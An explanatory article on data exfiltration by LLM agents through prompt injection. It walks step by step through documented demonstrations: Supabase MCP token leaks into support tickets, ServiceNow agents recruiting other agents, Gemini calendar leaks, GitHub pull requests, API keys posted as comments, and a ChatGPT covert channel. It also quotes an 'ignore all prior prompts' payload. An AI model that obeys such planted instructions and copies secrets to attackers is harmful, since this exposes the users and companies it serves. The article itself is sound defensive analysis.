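# How LLM agents leak private data by copying it from one table or tool to another, and how to prevent it

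## Agents, database permissions and injected instructions

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) can leak private data by copying it to a place where outsiders can read it. In a typical case, an outsider sends a company a support message that contains an instruction. An agent with access to the company's database reads the message while working for an employee, follows the instruction, looks up a secret, and writes it into the outsider's support ticket.

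The agent's account is allowed to read the table that holds the secret and to write to the ticket, so every permission check passes and nobody has to break into the database. The place the data comes from is called the source, and the place the agent writes it to is called the sink. Researchers have demonstrated the leak on Supabase, a hosted service for the PostgreSQL database, but it can happen wherever an agent reads text from strangers, has access to private records and writes somewhere strangers can read.

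### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, the client, treats some of that text as requests to run tools and feeds the results back to the model.

When an employee types "Summarise this week's open tickets", the client sends the model this request and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, in this case a database query for the week's open tickets. The client has the query run and adds the resulting rows to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output. The model may then call another tool, perhaps to fetch a customer's subscription record, and the client adds that result too. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a call. Everything the agent has read normally stays in the context, and any of it can appear in the arguments of a later call.

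Many agents reach their databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. The agent's client software requests the list of tools, passes it to the model, forwards the model's calls to the server and returns the results to the model. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

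The Model Context Protocol standard's *Tools* section (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on the user's prompts and its own understanding of the context. One of its sample tools, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a SQL query string. The model writes the query for such a tool, and the only firm limit on what the query can do is the permissions of the database account the server uses.

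The standard requires servers to implement access controls. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before the call goes out, to avoid malicious or accidental exfiltration. Many builders will be tempted to skip these two recommendations in an agent meant to run unattended. A tool result can carry notes on its audience, priority and modification time, but the standard describes no note for who wrote the text. A ticket from a stranger therefore reaches the model in the same form as a record that company staff entered.

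### Why a model can take data for a command

The stranger's ticket might end with a line telling the support assistant to read a certain table and post the contents in the thread. This line is an injected instruction, and the attack is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text instructing the system to approve the application, and the LLM may then approve it.

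Anyone who has built web applications will think of SQL injection, and the comparison is useful up to a point. In SQL injection a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command:

```sql
select * from products where name = '<input>'
```

A visitor who types `x' or 'a'='a` closes the quotation mark early, so the rest of the input becomes part of the command. The condition is then true for every row, and the database returns the whole table.

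There are two ways to prevent SQL injection. Escaping marks the visitor's quotation mark as an ordinary character, so that it no longer ends the string. A parameterised query keeps the visitor's input out of the command altogether. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `where name = $1`, and supplies the input separately as a value. The database parses the command before it uses the value, so nothing in the value can change what the command does. Both methods work because SQL has a grammar that the parser applies the same way every time.

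An LLM has no such parser to separate instructions from data. The client joins the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the contents of the ticket into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the model predicts what comes next. As David C puts it, there is "only ever 'next token'". *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes a merchant whose description of a matcha tea tells the reader to ignore all prior prompts and drop the users table. An agent asked only to summarise the products reads the description and deletes the table. Escaping the quotation marks in the description would not prevent this, because the text would still mean the same thing to the model.

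Developers can partly defend against injected instructions by training models to give the developer's instructions priority, marking untrusted passages as data, or running a detector that looks for instructions where none belong. Microsoft found that marking the data makes injection harder. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, reports that persistent attackers have kept getting past delimiters and that detectors have failed against attackers who adapt to them. The paper conjectures that defences inside the model will always fail against someone persistent enough. David C thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. Neither claim is proven, but both come from people who have seen a series of defences fail, and a developer would be unwise to rely on these defences alone to protect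 a customer database.

David C concludes that an attacker who can steer the model can do as much damage as one with direct access to the agent's tools. The amount of damage depends on the permissions of the account the tools use.

### Roles, grants and row-level security

PostgreSQL, or Postgres, runs every query as some role, which is its word for an account. Two kinds of rule limit a role.

A grant gives a role the right to perform an operation, such as reading or inserting, on a table or on certain columns of it. In the password-file example on the *Row Security Policies* page of PostgreSQL's manual, ordinary users can read the names and home phone numbers in a table but not the column of password hashes.

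Row-level security works within the table. The table's owner switches it on and writes policies, and each policy contains a condition that Postgres evaluates row by row. The following example uses Supabase's conventions, in which `authenticated` is the role of any signed-in user and `auth.uid()` returns that user's identifier:

```sql
alter table tickets enable row level security;

create policy "Customers read their own tickets"
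on tickets for select
to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = customer_id );
```

A customer who now requests all tickets gets only their own. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a policy to a `where` clause that Postgres adds to every query, and the customer cannot remove it by rewording the query. The `with check` clause tests rows that a user tries to write, so a customer cannot file a ticket under someone else's name. If row-level security is on and no policy exists, ordinary roles see no rows. When several policies apply, Postgres by default lets a row through if any one of them allows it, so one broad policy can override the limits set by stricter ones.

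According to the PostgreSQL documentation, superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass these policies, and a table's owner normally does too. Views, which are stored queries that behave like tables, usually run with their creator's rights, so they can return rows that the policies were meant to withhold.

Supabase makes one exempt account part of its standard design. Each request to a Supabase project carries a key, and Supabase's *API keys* sets out which Postgres role each key leads to:

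| Credential | Postgres role | Grants apply | Row policies apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable key, nobody signed in | `anon` | yes | yes |
| Publishable key, user signed in | `authenticated` | yes | yes |
| Secret key | `service_role` | yes | no |

The last row is the service role, an account for trusted back-end programs. (Supabase is retiring an older key also named `service_role`, but the new secret keys still use the role.) By design, the service role has full access to the project's data. Only grants can still limit it. If the owner revokes its right to a table, a query on that table fails with a permission error. When a policy hides a row from a role it applies to, the query succeeds but doesn't return that row. A reviewer who tests an agent's account by hand should be able to tell these two outcomes apart.

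Supabase recommends secret keys for scheduled jobs, servers that run their own authorisation checks, and back-office tools that check authorisation first. A conventional back-office tool contains code, written in advance, that decides whether the user may see a given customer's data before any query runs. An agent with a general SQL tool lacks that safeguard, even when it runs on a company's server and never in a customer's browser. The model chooses the query, and its choice depends on everything in its context, including the stranger's ticket.

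### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norman Hardy described this weakness and called a program that has it a confused deputy. Such a program acts for someone with less authority than itself, and that person tricks it into using its own authority. Hardy's example was a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. Users could choose the file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, not the user's, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

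The compiler could make this mistake because it had ambient authority, meaning that its standing permissions applied to any file it named. An agent with the service role has the same kind of authority over every table the role can read. The usual fix is to tie the permission to the request. If Hardy's user had had to pass the compiler a file already open for writing, instead of a file name, the attack would have failed, because the user could not have opened the billing file. Security engineers use the term "capability" for an object like this, which combines a reference to something with the right to use it.

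A handle is an identifier that a server issues so that a later call can refer back to something, such as a shopping basket. In the Model Context Protocol's advice, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and a server that authenticates its callers should check the caller's authorisation each time it receives one. This check is sound, but the caller is the agent, or the employee the agent runs for. The check doesn't cover the stranger who wrote the ticket, because the stranger never calls the server.

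David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies, unlike the compiler Hardy described in 1988. A programmer could fix that compiler by making it check the user's rights before it opened a file. An LLM has no single line of code where a programmer could make such a fix, because it does not separate one person's instructions from another's in the text it processes.

Running the agent under the employee's own account instead of the service role removes much of its excess authority and keeps it out of tables the employee isn't allowed to use. It does not stop the leak in the opening example if the employee can both read the secret and reply to customers, as many support engineers can.

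### Access control and flow control

Grants and row-level security are forms of access control, which determines whether an account may read or write a given table or row. Flow control restricts where particular data may end up.

In the opening example, Postgres checks whether the account may read the secrets table when the agent reads the secret, and whether it may write to the ticket table when the agent posts to the ticket. Both checks give the correct result, but Postgres makes each one independently. The leak breaks a rule something like "nothing from the secrets table may go where customers can read it". Applying that rule means comparing who can read the source with who can read the destination.

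A support agent doing its job might look up a customer's renewal date and write it into that customer's ticket. If it writes the date into another customer's ticket, it discloses private data. The agent's database grants can't allow the first write and block the second, because both use the same account, tables and operations. Row-level security can, but only if the agent's account is limited to one customer at a time.

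Summers and colleagues define this distinction precisely for databases. An access control policy refers to the database's tables and columns and takes effect when a query arrives. A data flow policy can also refer to properties of the query itself, such as which tables its results come from. They write *i* ⇝ *o* when an input row *i* contributes to an output row *o*, and a flow policy places conditions on that relation. For example, one rule lets a member of the public receive a statistic only if at least three people's records contributed to it. Simply allowing or denying access to the table can't enforce this rule, because the person may receive some results computed from the table but not others.

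*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a similar distinction between isolation, which determines whether an agent can access information, and information flow control, which constrains what happens to the information afterwards. For example, location data might be sent to an external network only after it has been anonymised.

Flow rules are harder to enforce than access rules, and agents make them harder still. A database can trace a copy that happens inside a single statement:

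```sql
insert into ticket_messages (ticket_id, body)
select 118, token from integration_tokens;
```

This command names both the source and the sink, so a rule about the pair could stop it. But an agent is more likely to run the `select` first, take the token into its context and issue a separate `insert` with the token typed out. The database then receives the string without any record of its source. The model may also have paraphrased or translated the data, or mixed it with something harmless. Once private and public text have passed through the same context, working out which input an output came from is an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

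## How the leak happens, step by step

In mid-2025, the security research team General Analysis published a demonstration of this leak in a small customer-support application, under a headline claiming that Supabase's MCP server could leak an entire SQL database. A customer with no special rights hid an instruction in a support ticket. A developer then asked the AI agent built into the code editor Cursor to list the latest tickets, and the agent copied a table of secret tokens into the customer's ticket.

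The MCP security survey *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) lists the case among "real-world incidents", but it was a simulation. It is evidence that the attack can work, though it provides little information about how often the attack would succeed or whether anyone has used it against a real company.

### The tables and the accounts

The application kept its data in three tables. `support_tickets` held the tickets and `support_messages` held the conversation in each one. `integration_tokens` held API tokens, which are secrets that programs use to log in to other services. Anyone who gets one can usually use the service in the company's name.

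Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, an analysis by a company that sells access gateways for agents, sets out what each party could do:

| Who | Database role | Support tables | `integration_tokens` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | own ticket and messages only | no access |
| Support worker | a limited support role | read tickets and reply | no access |
| Developer's agent in Cursor | `service_role` | full access | full access |

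(The leak would run the same way if customers signed in and used the `authenticated` role.)

The customer could not have got the tokens by asking the support worker, who could not open that table either. Of the three, only the developer's agent could read the tokens, and it could also write to the ticket that the customer was reading.

The agent reached the database through Supabase's MCP server, an open-source program that developers run themselves or use through a product such as Cursor. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build whole web applications, lists eleven tools in a later version of such a server. One of them, `execute_sql`, runs any SQL query, and another lists the tables in the database. An agent with the service role can read tokens through the general query tool, so nobody has to build a separate tool for that.

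### What each step read and wrote

1. The customer files a ticket through the ordinary support form. The message contains text addressed to the agent by name, which claims to be important and tells the agent to read the token table and post the contents in the same ticket. Postgres runs the insert as `anon`. It checks that this role may add rows to the support tables and that the row-level policy allows this particular row. The customer is writing to their own ticket, so both checks pass. The policy tests whose ticket it is, and a SQL condition has no dependable way to test whether a message would sway a language model.

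2. The developer asks Cursor to show the latest open ticket. The agent looks up the structure of the database, finds the newest ticket and reads its messages, including the planted text. Postgres checks whether `service_role` may read the support tables. It may, and this is also exactly what the developer asked for.

3. The agent follows the planted text and reads every row of `integration_tokens`. Postgres checks whether `service_role` may read that table, and again it may. The developer never mentioned tokens, but Postgres receives only a query and a role. It has no copy of the developer's request to compare with the query.

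4. The agent adds a new message to the customer's ticket, with the tokens as its text. Postgres checks whether `service_role` may insert into `support_messages`. A support tool needs that permission to post replies, so the check passes.

5. The customer reloads the ticket page. Postgres runs this query as `anon`, with row-level security on, and checks whether the new message belongs to the customer's own ticket. It does, so Postgres returns it and the tokens appear on the page.

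Accounts of the case differ on who runs the agent. In Pomerium's account and in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, a developer runs it. In *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, by Tansive, which makes an open-source tool for running agents, support staff use Cursor with elevated privileges. The steps are the same either way, but the difference matters when reviewing a real system, because a company may have given its support staff a carefully limited database role and then given them an agent that doesn't use it.

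The attacker in the demonstration knew the names of the agent and the table and used them in the planted text. Tansive's version assumes that the attacker also knew how the staff reached the database. An outsider would often have to guess these details, but they could submit as many support tickets as they liked. The agent can also look up table names itself, so a reviewer shouldn't count on the names staying secret.

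Tansive also reports that the attacker could delete the message after capturing the tokens. This works only if the application lets customers delete messages, a permission Pomerium does not list. If the attacker deletes the message, the stolen copy disappears from the ticket, and the company would need logs of the agent's queries to find out what happened.

### Why row-level security made no difference

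Row-level security was on throughout the demonstration and correctly limited what the customer could read. If the customer had queried `integration_tokens` directly, Postgres would have returned no rows. The customer also could not read other people's tickets.

The policies had no effect in steps 2 to 4 because the service role is exempt from them for both reads and writes. Even if a policy on `support_messages` allowed support staff to post only in tickets assigned to them, Postgres would have accepted the agent's message without checking that condition.

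When the customer came back in step 5, the policies applied again, but by then the tokens were in a row the customer was allowed to read. A policy that compares ticket numbers or customer identifiers can't check where the text in the row came from, so row-level security worked as intended and still let the customer read the stolen tokens.

Row-level security policies would have stopped any direct attempt by the attacker, so Pomerium understates their value when it concludes that they can protect data from honest users but not from a confused agent with too much privilege. The policies would also have limited the agent if it had connected under a role they apply to. Supabase has since built a product that works this way. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) describes servers on which every tool call runs as the signed-in user, so the existing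 policies decide what the agent can reach.

If the developer's agent had used the support worker's role, step 3 would have failed. But if that role can access all customers' tickets, as support roles often can, an attacker could plant an instruction to fetch another customer's messages instead of the tokens, and every check would still pass.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination that makes such an attack possible the "lethal trifecta". The agent has access to private data, reads content that may contain malicious instructions, and has some way to send data to the attacker. The attack needs all three. An agent that reads strangers' messages but has no access to private data, for example, has nothing to leak. An attacker also can't steer an agent that never reads text from strangers.

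In most attacks of this kind, according to Willison, the user has connected several MCP servers that supply the parts between them. One might read a mailbox while another opens web pages. A careful user could notice that combination. In the Supabase case one server supplied everything:

| Part of the trifecta | Where it was in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Private data | `integration_tokens` |
| Untrusted content | customers' messages in `support_messages` |
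| A way to send data out | new rows in `support_messages` |

The attack came in and the tokens went out through the same table. The agent wrote the tokens in a row of the company's own database, over the connection it needed for its work, and the company's website then showed that row to the customer. The agent never had to open a web page, send an email or contact the attacker's computer, so cutting off its internet access would not have stopped the leak, even with a firewall that blocked all its other outgoing traffic. A firewall that monitored data leaving the company would have logged the leak as a customer reading a support ticket.

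An agent's "way to send data out" is easy to overlook because it can be a comment field, a status note or any other column that an application displays to someone outside.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the company's reply to the demonstration, restates the trifecta "in technical terms" as a model that interprets natural language, autonomous tool calling, and access to private data. This list omits untrusted content, so almost any agent with a database connection would qualify, including one that reads only figures entered by a company's own accountants. Willison's version is more useful for a review because it prompts the reviewer to check who wrote the text the agent reads.

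Removing one part breaks the attack. Willison points out that a read-only connection would have prevented the leak in this case, since the agent could not have written the message. Tansive's replay of the attack used separate roles for separate jobs. The application developer's role could read the support tables but not the tokens, so Tansive rejected the query for them. The operations engineer's role could read the tokens but not `support_messages`.

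The operations role can easily regain one part of the trifecta, exposure to untrusted text, because its rules still allow it to read `support_tickets`. If that table has a subject line that customers write, as ticket tables often do, a stranger can put an instruction there.

The trifecta is a warning sign, but it does not prove that a particular leak is possible. A support agent limited to one customer's records has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. It can still be safe, because the customer who reads its replies already has access to everything it could put in them.

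### One statement or two

The tokens can travel from one table to the other in two ways. An agent can make the copy in a single SQL statement, an `insert` that takes its text from a `select` on `integration_tokens`. Or it can read the tokens and then type them into a separate command, here with invented column names:

```sql
select service, token from integration_tokens;

insert into support_messages (ticket_id, body)
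values (118, 'billing: tk-example-1, email: tk-example-2');
```

According to Pomerium, the agent in the demonstration issued two queries, a read followed by an insert. Whether the copy takes one query or two, the customer sees much the same message, and a role that can't read `integration_tokens` or can't write to `support_messages` can't make the copy. The number of queries matters a great deal for a defence that tries to follow the data.

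A database can block some of these leaks using provenance, a record of which stored rows contributed to a result. For example, a rule can refuse to store a message if any row of `integration_tokens` contributed to it. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes rules of this type, which name the table being written and set conditions on the contributing rows. When a single statement copies the tokens into a message, the contributing rows include the tokens, so the database can reject it. But if the agent reads the tokens and then types them into a separate statement, the database has no record of their source and the rule does not block the message. *Environment Steering* acknowledges this limit and says the method was meant for single database queries with explicit inputs and outputs.

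A stricter rule could refuse any message whose text has no recorded origin in the database. This would block tokens the agent types in, but it would also block every ordinary reply, because the agent types those in too.

Older database features such as access control, integrity constraints and triggers do no better. *Data Flow Control* (2026) argues that they govern permissions or stored data, not data while a query is using it. A trigger, for example, is code that the database runs whenever a row changes. A trigger on `support_messages` would run for both forms of the copy, but it would normally receive only the finished message. It could catch an exact copy by comparing the message with the stored tokens, but an instruction to put a space between the letters or write the tokens backwards would defeat that comparison.

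The defence can also sit outside the database, in the program that passes along the agent's tool calls. When the agent copies the tokens in two steps, this program handles them twice, first in the query result and then in the text of the insert. It can record that the agent has read something secret and refuse the later write. When the agent copies the tokens in a single SQL statement, they never leave the database. Postgres returns only a success message, so the tokens never enter the model's context, and a program that looks for secrets there would find none.

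The outside program can catch the single statement only if it reads the SQL before passing it on. Tansive does this with a script that parses each query and checks the tables it names against a list. The list can block either form of the copy from `integration_tokens`, but only by forbidding all access to the table, so an agent that legitimately needs the table needs a finer rule.

The attacker can influence whether the agent copies the data in a single statement or in a separate read and write, since either is equally easy to request in the planted text. A builder who protects only one route should expect an attacker to try the other.

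Summers and colleagues describe prompt injection as a data flow problem and propose the rule that "unsanitized data should not flow into the prompt". In the demonstration, this rule would apply at step 2, before either form of the copy. It would have stopped the attack, but also the developer's request to read what customers had written. A builder can restrict an agent to queries written in advance, but Summers and colleagues object that this requires predicting all the data that future tasks will need.

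### The dispute over the demonstration

In September 2025, Supabase replied that it had no report of a customer losing data through MCP. It said the MCP server had not bypassed row-level security, which remained "fully enforced", although the agent in the demonstration ran at a higher privilege. It also said the weakness came from how language models use tools and was not specific to MCP.

The lack of reports matters because the headline could make readers think data had already been stolen. But it is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack, because the stolen tokens look like an ordinary reply in a customer's ticket, and a company that noticed them might not tell its database provider. Supabase is right about how row-level security works, as the steps above show, but the policies still don't protect a developer whose agent connects with the service role.

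The headline also overstated the demonstration, in which the agent leaked one table. The agent could have read the other tables with the same role, but an attacker would have had to get it to copy each one.

In July 2025, a Supabase engineer said in the Hacker News discussion *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) that General Analysis had not followed the company's disclosure process or answered its messages. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately before publishing it, so that the company has time to fix it. The engineer added that the published attack had stopped working after Supabase put warnings around query results a few weeks earlier, but called these measures mitigations rather than a complete solution.

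Critics in the same discussion thought the warnings missed the point because the agent should never have had such access. One compared them to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript and then running it with full trust, an approach that "has never, ever worked". The commenter proposed splitting the work between two model contexts, one that reads tickets and another that can run SQL, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. Cursor has only one context, and the commenter saw this as a reason not to connect it to a production database, which holds real customers' data.

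The complaint about disclosure concerns the researchers' conduct, not whether the attack works. The critics are right about the access, because the agent could not have copied tokens it was unable to read, whatever the ticket said. But the set-up they condemned was not unusual. In Supabase's reply, the writer said he too disputed it at first, until he realised that many people who build software with AI tools have no separate test database and work directly on the live one. He advised against ever connecting agents directly to production data.

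It is still an open question how much a supplier should do for customers who will connect the agent anyway. Willison credited Supabase with recommending read-only access in its documentation, and urged it to warn users much more explicitly about prompt injection. The reply discussed the risk openly and listed documented problems with other software, including GitHub's MCP server, Claude Desktop and an MCP server for WhatsApp.

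## Where else agents have copied private data

In the Supabase leak, the agent copied data between two tables in one database, but an agent can leak data into anything it writes to that the wrong person can read. Between May 2025 and September 2026, security researchers got agents to put private data into support tickets, a calendar event, a public pull request, comments on proposed code changes and the metadata of a software package. Most of these agents had no service role and ran with the user's ordinary permissions.

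### Support tickets

Companies use ServiceNow's software to track IT incidents and staff requests, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents that work on those records. In late 2025, AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, published a demonstration by its researcher Aaron Costello.

Costello set up a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket and wrote in its description that any agent reading it could finish its task only by first copying in the description of another, restricted ticket. He added that an agent that couldn't do this alone could look for other agents to help. The injected instructions took effect when an administrator started an agent that read and summarised incident tickets.

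This agent had a narrow job, but ServiceNow lets agents pass tasks to one another. A component called the Orchestrator searches the agent's team for an agent suited to the task. This team included a record-management agent that could read, create and update records in a large group of tables. The restricted text appeared in the attacker's ticket, which the attacker could open because they owned it.

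The agents copied the private data from one ticket's description into another's, in the same table. A reviewer who listed their permissions table by table would have seen only that they could read and update ticket descriptions, which is normal for a ticketing agent. ServiceNow's access rules apply to individual records, and they stopped the low-privileged user from opening the restricted ticket. They did not stop the agents, because Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of whoever started the interaction.

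Agents could recruit each other only if the model supported it, they were on the same team and each was marked as discoverable. All three conditions held by default. Both models that customers could choose supported the feature, and publishing agents to the same chat channel put them on one team and made them discoverable, often without the user noticing. A planted instruction can therefore do more than the tools listed for a single agent would allow. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and, on a system that could send mail, to email the contents of records to an outsider.

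ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. After Costello contacted ServiceNow, its security staff confirmed that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation. Costello called the discovery alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default options (The Hacker News, 2025). AppOmni calls such settings misconfigurations, although agent discovery was on by default. The attack also needed tools that run without a person's approval, and ServiceNow lets customers choose whether each tool requires it.

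An outside customer can attack in the same way. Atlassian's Jira Service Management gives companies a web portal where customers file support tickets. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated the leak for the network security company Cato Networks in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They filed a malicious ticket through the portal. A support engineer then processed it with a Claude model connected to Atlassian's MCP server, and the agent wrote internal company data back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it without ever having access to the MCP server.

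Waizel and colleagues' report is less detailed than Costello's. It describes the outcome, with a video, but omits the text of the malicious ticket and the number of attempts. They also found many companies' service portals with a Google search, but the search can't show which of those companies have connected an agent to their tickets.

They also describe an attack, apparently untested, in which the agent writes somewhere only employees can read. An attacker who has taken over a business partner's email account files a request, and a product manager answers it with an AI tool. An instruction injected through the request makes the agent comment on every open issue with a link to a fake internal page. An employee who follows the link downloads malware. No private data leaves the company when the agent writes the comments, so someone checking only the places outsiders can read would miss this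 path.

In an undated note to customers that doesn't mention the demonstration, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients "a customer-elected action" and acknowledges that models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions. It suggests giving the agent as little access as possible, having a person approve any action that changes data, vetting the source of every tool and logging what the agent does. Willison (2025) compared the demonstration with Atlassian's promise that its server would keep data secure and within users' permissions. The leak stayed within those permissions, because the engineer was allowed to read the internal data and to write in the ticket.

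### Calendar events

A calendar also takes in text from strangers, through invitations. In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can read and change a user's Google Calendar. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sends an invitation with an instruction in its description, which has no effect until the user asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they have any meetings on Tuesday.

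To answer, Gemini reads the calendar, including the attacker's invitation. It then follows the instruction by summarising the user's private meetings for a particular day and putting the summary in the description of a new event. The user gets a harmless reply. Miggo said the attack needs no direct user interaction, which is true only in that the user does nothing unusual.

Whether the new event leaks data depends on who can see it, which the agent doesn't control. Miggo reported that the attacker could read it in "many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE (2026) said "some". Neither gives a count. Some companies let colleagues see each other's calendars by default, which would make every colleague a possible reader. The same write could leak data in one company but not in another, so a reviewer has to check the calendar's sharing settings as well as the agent's tools.

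The attack got past Google's defences against malicious prompts because each instruction looked plausible on its own, since people do ask calendar assistants to summarise a day and create events. Google confirmed the findings and has since mitigated the problem.

The security firm Praetorian showed that a form field can serve the same purpose. It had LLM assistants write their system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) into form fields in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable-looking string of letters and digits. Praetorian concluded that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may leak data, even if the developer has tightly restricted the chat.

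### Pull requests and review threads

GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. On a public repository, anyone can read pull requests, which are proposals to change the code, and can normally file issues, such as bug reports. An attacker can therefore plant text in an issue and read whatever an agent copies into a pull request.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack on a test user with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers filed an issue containing an injected instruction in the public repository. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop and connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to check the repository's open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched data from the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one. The pull request revealed the name of a private project,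 the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so a careful user could have refused. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Its report calls the attack a critical vulnerability in the GitHub server, but also explains that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching the server. The explanation is more accurate than the label. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also describes everything in the attack as "working as designed". Invariant Labs' report includes no response from GitHub.

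They propose limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the attack when the agent moved from the public repository to a private one. It would also block legitimate jobs that span two repositories. Because it covers only GitHub, an agent that can read the user's email could still copy a message into a pull request. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, and DevClass cautions that tools of this kind are not a complete fix.

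Other coding agents run unattended, in automated jobs that many projects start whenever someone proposes a change. These jobs often hold secrets, such as the key the agent uses to call its model. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published an attack they called "Comment and Control". According to OODAloop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, Guan typed an instruction into the title of a pull request, and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review posted its own API key as a comment. The same injection worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. As in the Supabase case, the stolen key appeared on the same page as the attacker's instruction.

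In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (July 2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security, which makes AI agents for penetration testing, described an attack on a similar sequence of steps. It starts with a pull request whose description looks like a tidy bug report. An agent reads it, picks out shell commands, gets them approved, runs them and posts their output on the thread. Meged tested this on the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the configurations those companies ship or recommend.

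Meged blames the harness, the program around the model that approves commands and handles their output. The harness approves commands that only read data, then publishes their output by default. Neither decision looks wrong on its own. A read-only database connection would have prevented the Supabase leak but would not help against this attack, because the harness publishes whatever the agent reads.

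The three companies' products failed in different ways, and the article reports leaked secrets only for Anthropic's. In Google's Gemini CLI, the harness did not enforce a restriction that the operator had set. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* adds that a crafted settings file could run commands on the host machine before the sandbox, the restricted environment for running code, started. Google's advisory gave this the highest possible severity score, 10.0. OpenAI's Codex carried an attacker's instructions from one stage of a job into the next, which treated them as trusted. The Google and OpenAI flaws could lead to a leak by letting an attacker take over part of the job, but they are not themselves examples of copied data.

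Anthropic fixed each problem Meged reported and paid him a bounty each time. He thinks the fixes were competent, but each one showed him where the new boundary was and where to look next. In the last round he recovered secrets without connecting to an outside server, writing anything or leaving logs. He did not name the channel in the interview. He says Anthropic treated him well, but he complains that paying for one bug at a time lets a company treat each as closed while the underlying exposure remains. This is one researcher's account of his own work.

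### A package store shared by separate accounts

ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are meant to isolate each user's work from other users'. *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, by Alexey Bukhteyev, published by Check Point Research on 8 September 2026, described a way to pass data between these containers.

The containers had no ordinary internet connection, but OpenAI let every one reach an internal package store for the software libraries that code often needs. The store ran on Artifactory, a commercial product that lets users attach named values, called properties, to stored files. ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the containers needed their credentials only to fetch packages but could also use them to change some properties. The researchers wrote a test property from one ChatGPT account and read it from another.

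The attack then had four steps:

1. The attacker gets an instruction into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation, a prompt the victim copies, or a custom version of ChatGPT.
2. The attacker writes a command into a property in the package store.
3. The victim sends an ordinary message. ChatGPT answers it and, out of the victim's sight, fetches the command and carries it out.
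4. ChatGPT writes the result into the store, and the attacker reads it from a separate account.

In the demonstration, the command made ChatGPT retrieve data from the victim's connected Gmail account. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*, the attacker could get only what the victim's session was already allowed to reach. The headline of TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* is true, but a stranger had to plant the instruction before reading anyone's mail.

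A list of ChatGPT's tools would not have revealed this sink, because neither a Gmail connection for reading mail nor a package store for installing software looks like a way to send messages to another customer. The store also worked in both directions, so the attacker could keep sending new commands once the instruction was in place. Read-only credentials for the store would have closed this channel. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the store, and the researchers warned that other AI platforms might have similar weaknesses.

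### The agent's own reply

An agent's reply can also leak private data, even when no outsider is involved and nobody has planted an instruction. Anyone who can see the conversation can read the reply, which may mean one employee, everyone in a company chat channel or, on a public code review, anyone. Gemini and ChatGPT, by contrast, gave their users harmless replies while the private data went elsewhere.

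An agent can leak private data when it runs under a shared account with wider rights than the person asking. Suppose a company connects a chat assistant to its database through one account that can read every table, and lets all staff use it. A salesperson asks why the support department's costs have risen. The agent looks at the payroll table and replies that two named engineers received large raises. The database allows this because it checks only the shared account's permissions, not the salesperson's.

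A chart can reveal private data just as text can. If the assistant draws a bar chart of average pay by team, the bar for a team of one shows that person's salary. In a team of two, each member can work out the other's salary from the average. For example, if the average is 70,000 and one member earns 62,000, the other earns 78,000. A check that searches the output for copied payroll rows would miss these leaks, because the chart contains no such rows.

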